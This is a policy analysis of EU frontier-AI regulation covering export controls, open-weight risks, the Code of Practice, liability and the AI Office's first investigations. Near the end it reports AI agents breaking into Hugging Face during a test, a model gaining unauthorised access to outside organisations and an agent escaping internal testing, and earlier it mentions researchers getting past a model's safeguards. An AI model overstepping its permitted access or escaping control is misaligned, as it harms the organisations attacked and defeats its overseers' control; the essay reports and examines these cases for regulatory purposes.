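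A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order.

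The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had promised this access in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and a newer version, 5.1, remained closed for the time being. In June, the CEPS commentary had already listed ENISA among the organisations with access to Mythos, which may refer to the promise or to an earlier version.

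The Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect that August, would not have prevented any of this. Under them, the Commission can ban a model, which is of little use to a government seeking access to it, but it cannot make an American company sell a model in Europe, let alone overrule an American export control.

Expertise may matter more. Anthropic named the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but named no EU body. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its institute has staff who can test frontier models. After the order, Anthropic also promised to give US agencies expanded early access to future models and to tell them promptly about new ways around their safeguards. In January 2025, Meyers expected that a deregulating Trump administration would be unlikely to challenge Europe as a global standard-setter.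 By mid-2026, according to the Associated Press, the president had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI was limiting a new model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. For a few weeks, the US had the strictest control on frontier models, and did not base it on a published standard.

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, conclude that Europe has confused making rules with shaping technology. They quote a Commission action plan of 7 July 2026, which promises a European "blueprint" for access to advanced AI, with contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. The plan also estimates that European frontier capacity would require hundreds of billions of euros in investment. Sevenard and Cook consider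 a contingency plan useful but no substitute for models that nobody abroad can switch off. Their forecast that Europe will become a vassal relies heavily on a fictional scenario set in the 2030s. Their narrower point about dependence on foreign models is supported by a real case, in which European customers lost a commercial product overnight and their governments had no say.

### Dangerous models that anyone can download

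Withholding a model protects the public only until someone else releases an equally capable one. The CEPS commentary is about what happens if that release is open-weight. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the preview version completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. If a developer published the weights of a similar model, anyone with suitable hardware could run it and remove its safeguards.

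The commentary puts the lag between closed and open models at about six months. As evidence it cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer in conversation, so it is a poor guide to hacking ability. In the pessimistic scenario, an open equivalent of Mythos appears within 18 months, much later than the commentary's title suggests. In the optimistic scenario, developers share dangerous capabilities first with defenders, who use the lag to repair their systems, though the first companies to get Mythos were as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

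On paper, the AI Act covers such a model. It exempts open-weight models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer outside the EU that places a model on the European market must appoint a representative in the EU. The commentary therefore finds that the legal text "mostly already covers this" and that enforcement is the weak point.

Its example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The case shows the practical difficulty of enforcement, though it does not test the AI Act, because Italy acted under privacy law and the Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. The Commission can fine a company that has European customers to lose, but a developer that gives its model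 away may have no European revenue, and a withdrawal order does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

Non-divisibility normally helps the EU but works against it here. A developer cannot publish a model file for the rest of the world and keep it out of Europe. If one country's lax rules allow publication, the model becomes available in every other country.

The first of the commentary's two remedies is for the AI Office to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. This is quite practical for open-weight models, since the Office can download them without anyone's permission, though it needs specialists and computing power to test them. Testing that starts after publication cannot prevent the first copies from being downloaded, but it can show European companies and agencies what attackers can now do, and it would give the Commission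 evidence to act on.

The second remedy is to place duties, which the commentary does not specify, on platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These duties would probably require new legislation, despite the commentary's claim that the task is to enforce existing law, because Article 55 binds a model's developer and not the website that hosts it. The commentary also argues against banning open models on the grounds that files spread through mirror sites and peer-to-peer networks, but they would spread the same way after a platform took a model down.

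A check before the first upload would work better than a takedown, as long as the developer uses a platform that the EU can regulate. A Chinese company could publish on a Chinese site instead. Capable attackers would look there, but fewer amateurs would, and the commentary's main concern is that a powerful open model would let less expert people mount serious attacks. The largest open models also need server hardware that most amateurs would have to rent, so cloud companies are another possible point of control, which the commentary does not consider. Platform checks would slow access for European businesses that build on open models, so these businesses would care a lot about how quickly the AI Office could clear a model.

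## Whether simplification leaves room for limits on frontier AI

Removing a model from the market is the harshest limit EU law now allows on frontier AI. Milder limits include requiring developers to assess and report risks, and placing conditions on a model's release. A harsher one would cap or ban the development of certain models. The competitiveness objection is much stronger against some of these limits than others, and simplification has so far hardly changed any of them.

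### Duties to assess and report

Article 55 and the Code of Practice already require developers to assess and report systemic risks. Zach Meyers accepts these duties, though he is wary of new technology laws. In *Implementing the AI Act*, published by the Centre for European Reform in December 2024, he advised the EU to make its existing rules clear and objective before adding more. But he praised the Act for setting outcomes and letting developers choose how to meet them. Developers of systemic-risk models must "mitigate" the risks, whereas a duty to eliminate them might be impossible to meet. He also favoured co-regulation, in which companies and regulators work out together what a broad duty means in practice, because developers know far more about their models than any public authority does.

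His support came with conditions, including that the Code put the Act's duties into practice without adding to them. Nearly a thousand participants were helping to draft it on a short timetable, and he feared that untested ideas would get in. He also worried about the Commission's power to redefine which models pose systemic risk, since a company could design a model under light duties and later face heavy ones. In *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, written after he had moved to the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) in Brussels, Meyers (2025) connected this worry to investment. He argued that hardly any AI company was profitable, so investors were betting on distant returns and needed stable rules.

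On paper, the final Code meets the first condition. It describes itself as guidance that creates no new obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The second condition is harder to meet because the Commission would need the same power that worries Meyers in order to raise the computing threshold and spare smaller companies.

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) of the European Policy Centre, another Brussels think tank, argue that the Code's requirements are too weak. They traced it through four drafts and found that the last one dropped protection for whistleblowers. Developers must report serious incidents promptly, but they must give the AI Office a full report on a model only when they release it. By then, they argue, it may be too late to act on a dangerous new ability. They want developers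 to send interim reports before release and the whistleblower protection to be restored. They still call the Code an acceptable compromise. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions. Both organisations campaign for stronger AI safety rules, so the brief is not independent of that side of the debate.

Meyers would presumably object that interim reports go beyond the Act. But Article 55 gives Torchio and Goodger some support, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The economic objection to their proposal is weak, because developers already test their models during training and a report that needs no approval doesn't delay a release. The main drawback would be the risk of leaks, since the AI Office would hold details of unreleased products.

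### Conditions on release

A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU. The closest equivalent is in the Code, whose signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They must also let outside evaluators test a new systemic-risk model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, but the Commission can now overrule that decision.

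In Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), Bertin Martens calls for an end to "excessive precaution" and argues that the market punishes companies for bad models long before regulators can. His example is Google, which paused image generation in its Gemini model in 2024 because of inaccuracies. Market pressure works when the customers who suffer from a fault can go elsewhere, but it works less well when the harm falls on outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier.

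Martens would also widen the omnibus's planned EU-level regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can experiment without immediately meeting every rule. He wants it to cover the development and deployment of AI models in general, mainly as relief from regulation. Daniel Schnurr, a research fellow at CERRE, sees an additional benefit in finding out what a system does before it spreads. Schnurr (2025), in *The digital omnibus*, points out that the risks of autonomous agents are hard to understand before people use them.

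The competitiveness objection is stronger here, because a review before release makes European companies wait. How long they wait depends a lot on who decides. Martens recalls that several advanced models reached the EU nearly a year late because 27 national data protection authorities interpreted the GDPR differently. A single office with a fixed deadline would cause much less delay. For instance, the US government's voluntary vetting of new models lasts up to 30 days.

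### How the institutes judged the omnibus

Martens thought the AI omnibus would create more uncertainty than it removed. The original Act had already led to about two dozen implementing acts and sets of guidelines, and the Commission was promising more. He expected these to take years, to become legal standards in practice without lawmakers' control, and to be out of date by the time they appeared. He also expected the omnibus itself to take at least a year, and it took eight months, but his complaint about guidelines doesn't depend on that forecast.

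Schnurr was kinder, calling the changes positive but limited. He thought the delay for high-risk systems was reasonable because the technical standards were far from ready, and noted that the Commission had kept the Act's general structure of risk tiers. Neither economist described the omnibus as a retreat from frontier rules. Martens wrote that the delay would not affect general-purpose models except in high-risk uses.

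Officials kept repeating that simplification does not mean deregulation. Before the Commission published its proposal, Hannes Berggren replied in a paper for CER that simplification would probably require changes to substantive rules, and he gave the GDPR as an example. Meyers likewise thought that the AI Act's real burden was in its substantive requirements, which did not seem to be up for debate.

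If they are right, cutting paperwork will save companies little, and companies will soon ask for further cuts. In Mariniello's terms, the EU will run out of reforms that improve one public good without harming the other. Neither Berggren nor Meyers asks the EU to weaken Article 55, but it would be harder to defend if a second round of cuts openly targeted the substance of the rules.

### The rule that simplification removed

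The Commission went further than delay and abandoned the AI liability directive, which would have helped victims of AI systems to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would probably withdraw the 2022 proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal was in trouble before his speech. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that the Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

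Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The criticism is fair, since each country writes a directive into its own law, but withdrawing it left the existing fragmentation in place. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) points out that AI companies face 27 national liability regimes, which only the largest American and Chinese companies can easily handle.

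The CEPS commentary therefore proposes a single regulation that would apply directly throughout the EU. The riskier the system, the less victims would have to prove, and courts could hold the developer of the underlying model liable as well as the company that built a product on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) also favours harmonised rules. He would limit strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to high-risk systems and make a single operator responsible. This would be simpler for victims, but it might not hold the developers of frontier models liable when someone else operates the system.

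To show that liability rules help the economy, the CEPS commentary cites a 2020 study by the European Parliament's research service, which put the gain at up to €498.3 billion. According to the passage quoted in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, the study estimated that EU action on liability would add €54.8 billion by 2030 through more AI research and development, and reached €498.3 billion only by including "other broader impacts". CEPS mentions this condition and gives fewer accidents as an example. But it uses the larger figure to rebut the claim that liability kills innovation, even though only the smaller one, about 11% of the total, is about innovation. The study also came out before ChatGPT and two years before the Commission's proposal, so it did not estimate the value of the withdrawn directive or of the regulation CEPS wants.

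Other evidence suggests that the benefit is real but does not show how large it is. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) reports that liability was the most common external obstacle in a 2020 survey, named by 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI. The Commission also estimated that EU action would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5% to 7%. Meyers, who is usually critical of extra rules, called the withdrawal "unfortunate" because the directive could have clarified who is responsible for what.

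The withdrawal also fits badly with Draghi's advice to judge AI models by demonstrated risks, since liability law does that. But liability law cannot replace the duties in Article 55, because a large enough disaster would cost more than the developer could pay, and compensation would come too late for many of the victims.

### Removal from the market

Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, so the open question is whether it can use this power well. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, Prović (2025) wrote that the Code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to hire more technical experts and point to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has 250 employees. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that governments pay AI experts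 nearly as much as industry does.

Of the powers the EU already has, the Commission's power to withdraw a model faces the strongest competitiveness objection. European companies would lose a tool that their competitors kept, whereas every country lost Fable 5 when the US government's order took it offline in June 2026. A withdrawal would be easiest to justify for a model with a specific dangerous ability and close substitutes on the market.

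### Artificial general intelligence and Europe's leverage

In the joint RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They praise the Code as a global benchmark and see the commitments of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others as proof that Europe can shape frontier AI without leading in it. They add that companies will offer Europe different features if its rules become unstable or fragmented.

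Their main recommendation is that the Commission President appoint someone of Draghi's stature to write a report, ideally within six months, on how Europe should prepare for AGI. By one count they cite, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations after a year, so a new report may also go largely unimplemented. They reply that Draghi changed how politicians discuss competitiveness, and that spending hundreds of billions of euros on the wrong plan would be worse than spending six months on a study.

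Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the report, also contributed to "Europe 2031", a fictional scenario from June 2026. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a continent that falls behind in AI, loses much of its access to American models when the US rations them by country, and is sidelined economically and politically. Its recommendations include a huge expansion of computing capacity in partnership with American companies, and a coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada and Japan. The coalition could use its members' positions in the AI supply chain to secure access to frontier models or demand safer ones.

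Juijn told Science|Business that Europe will struggle to enforce the Code without such leverage (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). He expects a severe shortage of computing capacity, which would leave American developers with little reason to keep serving Europeans. But chip shortages can end, and a developer that has to recover the cost of training will want European customers back.

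The technology policy analyst Frederike Kaltheuner shares the authors' frustration with slow EU policy but rejects their remedy. She calculates that their goal of hosting 15% of the world's AI computing by 2031 would require 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today. Running continuously, that capacity would use more electricity than Germany did in 2024. The scenario assumes that leading models keep a lasting advantage and that users gain more from them than they pay. She objects that the scenario dramatises the consequences of ignoring these premises if they are true but omits the consequences of acting on them if they are false.

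Kaltheuner writes that if Europe's economy ran on a few American models, decisions about their safety and about independent audits would be made elsewhere or be subject to negotiation. She therefore expects Europe to lose control by giving up too much for access, whereas Juijn expects enforcement to fail if Europe has too little access to bargain with. One alternative Kaltheuner proposes is for Europe to adapt open-weight models. This would reduce its dependence on American companies, but the Commission would also find these models the hardest to withdraw.

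### Caps and bans on development

The AI Act bans certain uses of AI but does not limit how capable a model may become. Developers may train models above its computing threshold, though doing so triggers duties. A limit on superintelligence would therefore need a new law or an international agreement. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

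The Bruegel, CEPS, CER and CERRE papers on simplification neither propose a limit on frontier AI nor argue against one. They cover existing laws and laws the Commission had proposed, so the omission is not evidence of opposition. Negele and colleagues want their proposed report to set out a European vision for international AGI governance, which could include a limit. None of the five recommendations in Europe 2031 is a cap on development, although in its story the US and China both ban open-weight frontier models after a wave of ransomware attacks.

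The strength of the economic objection depends on which other countries accept the limit. A cap in the EU alone would restrain almost nobody, since American and Chinese companies train nearly all the largest models, and it could drive Mistral's most ambitious work abroad. A cap that the US and China also observed would hardly hurt Europe's relative position and might improve it, because Negele and colleagues estimate that European models are six to twelve months behind the leaders. Europe would still forgo any economic benefits of superintelligence. The harder problem is getting the US and China to agree.

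Europe has one unusual asset for such a negotiation. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the EU and the Netherlands can influence who can build large AI computing centres. Negele and colleagues think this could help shape global rules, but they warn against overestimating it because ASML depends on American technology, export controls are mainly a national matter, and China could retaliate.

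### The first investigations

The Commission is now testing how far its existing powers reach. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The questions concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip into January (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,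 2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If an agent escapes during an internal test of an unreleased model, the developer can argue that this exemption covers the whole episode.

The Commission could argue that the agents' attacks on real companies were testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. But the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an escape. Article 55's reference to risks from a model's development is more promising. The exemption would also be little help to a developer whose agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe. Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how the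 companies monitor the use of their models. A case about those duties could succeed even if the escape itself were exempt. Fines are a separate problem, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose them.

A broad reading of the exemption would do little for European competitiveness, since most frontier testing takes place in the United States. It would also leave the AI Office with little authority over the period that worries Torchio and Goodger, when a developer is already running a powerful model it has not released to the public. If the Commission loses on this point, it will have to ask the Parliament and the member states to approve a new duty on developers, even though it has promised companies fewer duties.
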